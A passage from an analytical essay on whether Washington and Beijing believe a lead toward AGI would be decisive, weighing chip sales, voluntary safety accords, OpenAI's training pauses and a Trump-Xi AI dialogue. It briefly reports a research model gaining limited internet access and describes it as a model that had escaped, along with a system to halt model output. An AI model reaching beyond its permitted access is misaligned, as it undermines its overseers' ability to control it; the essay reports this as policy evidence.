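An example with invented numbers shows why such a choice is stronger evidence than a slogan. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a government believes in a decisive lead. Suppose also that 90 per cent of governments with that belief would call AI a winner-takes-all race, as would 80 per cent of those that only want market share. Hearing the slogan then raises the observer's estimate to 53 per cent. If 10 per cent of the believers would sell the chips, compared with 60 per cent of the others,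 seeing the sale then lowers the estimate to about 16 per cent.

A believer could still defend the sale. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have more reason to make its own. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that some analysts think earlier technology restrictions sped up Chinese progress by forcing the country to become more self-reliant. But the argument makes more sense for someone who expects a long competition. If AGI were two years away and would settle everything, it would hardly matter who made China's chips in 2035, while chips sold today could help train the decisive model. The sale may also show only that Nvidia out-lobbied the believers, since officials in the same government can disagree.

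Trump's treatment of American companies also suggests that he doesn't think any of them is about to build something that could disarm China. If he did, he would probably want much more control over that company. Instead, on the day he renamed AI, six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

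OpenAI has shown that a leading company can pause some of its work. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

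These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes any halt impossible, but the companies gave up little by pausing. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead. If capability grows tenfold a year, a rival improves by about 7 per cent in that time, and if it grows a thousandfold, by about 23 per cent. A company that believed in a decisive lead could easily accept this delay to fix a model that had escaped, since losing control of the model would also make it lose the race. It would be more revealing if OpenAI stopped for six months while a Chinese competitor caught up.

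Negotiation has also required little of either government so far. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Xi said the two powers were responsible for keeping AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi (2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump meant to leave American regulation of advanced AI unchanged.

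Both leaders may simply want to avoid a disaster, and nothing they agreed to would slow AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. An agreement to let inspectors into each other's largest data centres would be much better evidence that both governments thought they could accept a tie in AI.

### Whether the two governments' beliefs match

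The idea that whoever reaches AGI first would dominate permanently appears, on public evidence, to have more influence in the United States than in China. It has had prominent American advocates for years, some of them close to the White House, and it probably influenced policy under Biden. There is little sign of it in Chinese plans. But Americans conduct much of this debate in essays and congressional hearings, while China's leaders conduct theirs in private, so the absence of such statements in Beijing is weaker evidence of disbelief than it would be in Washington.

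The two governments' actions are more alike than their statements. As of late 2026, both treat AI mainly as an industry, leave most of the work to competing companies and want the rest of the world to use their countries' products. The people most convinced that a lead would be decisive are essayists, company heads and former government advisers. They could regain influence under the next president, or sooner if AI suddenly advanced.

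Each side's view of the other may matter more. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the first line of the Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. Beijing accuses Washington of trying to build a monopoly on AI, and according to an article in China-US Focus, the Chinese side often sees formal cooperation on sensitive technology as not worth the risk. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that describing the relationship mainly as a race will deepen this mistrust.

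China's leaders have heard Americans talk about dominance for years and have faced US chip controls, and they cannot be sure that Trump's advisers mean market share by the word. They might therefore race because they think the White House believes a lead in AI would be decisive, though the current White House only half believes it. American officials point to a Chinese race that may not exist. Each government already accuses the other of racing, and these suspicions could lead both to do so even if both doubted that a lead would be decisive.
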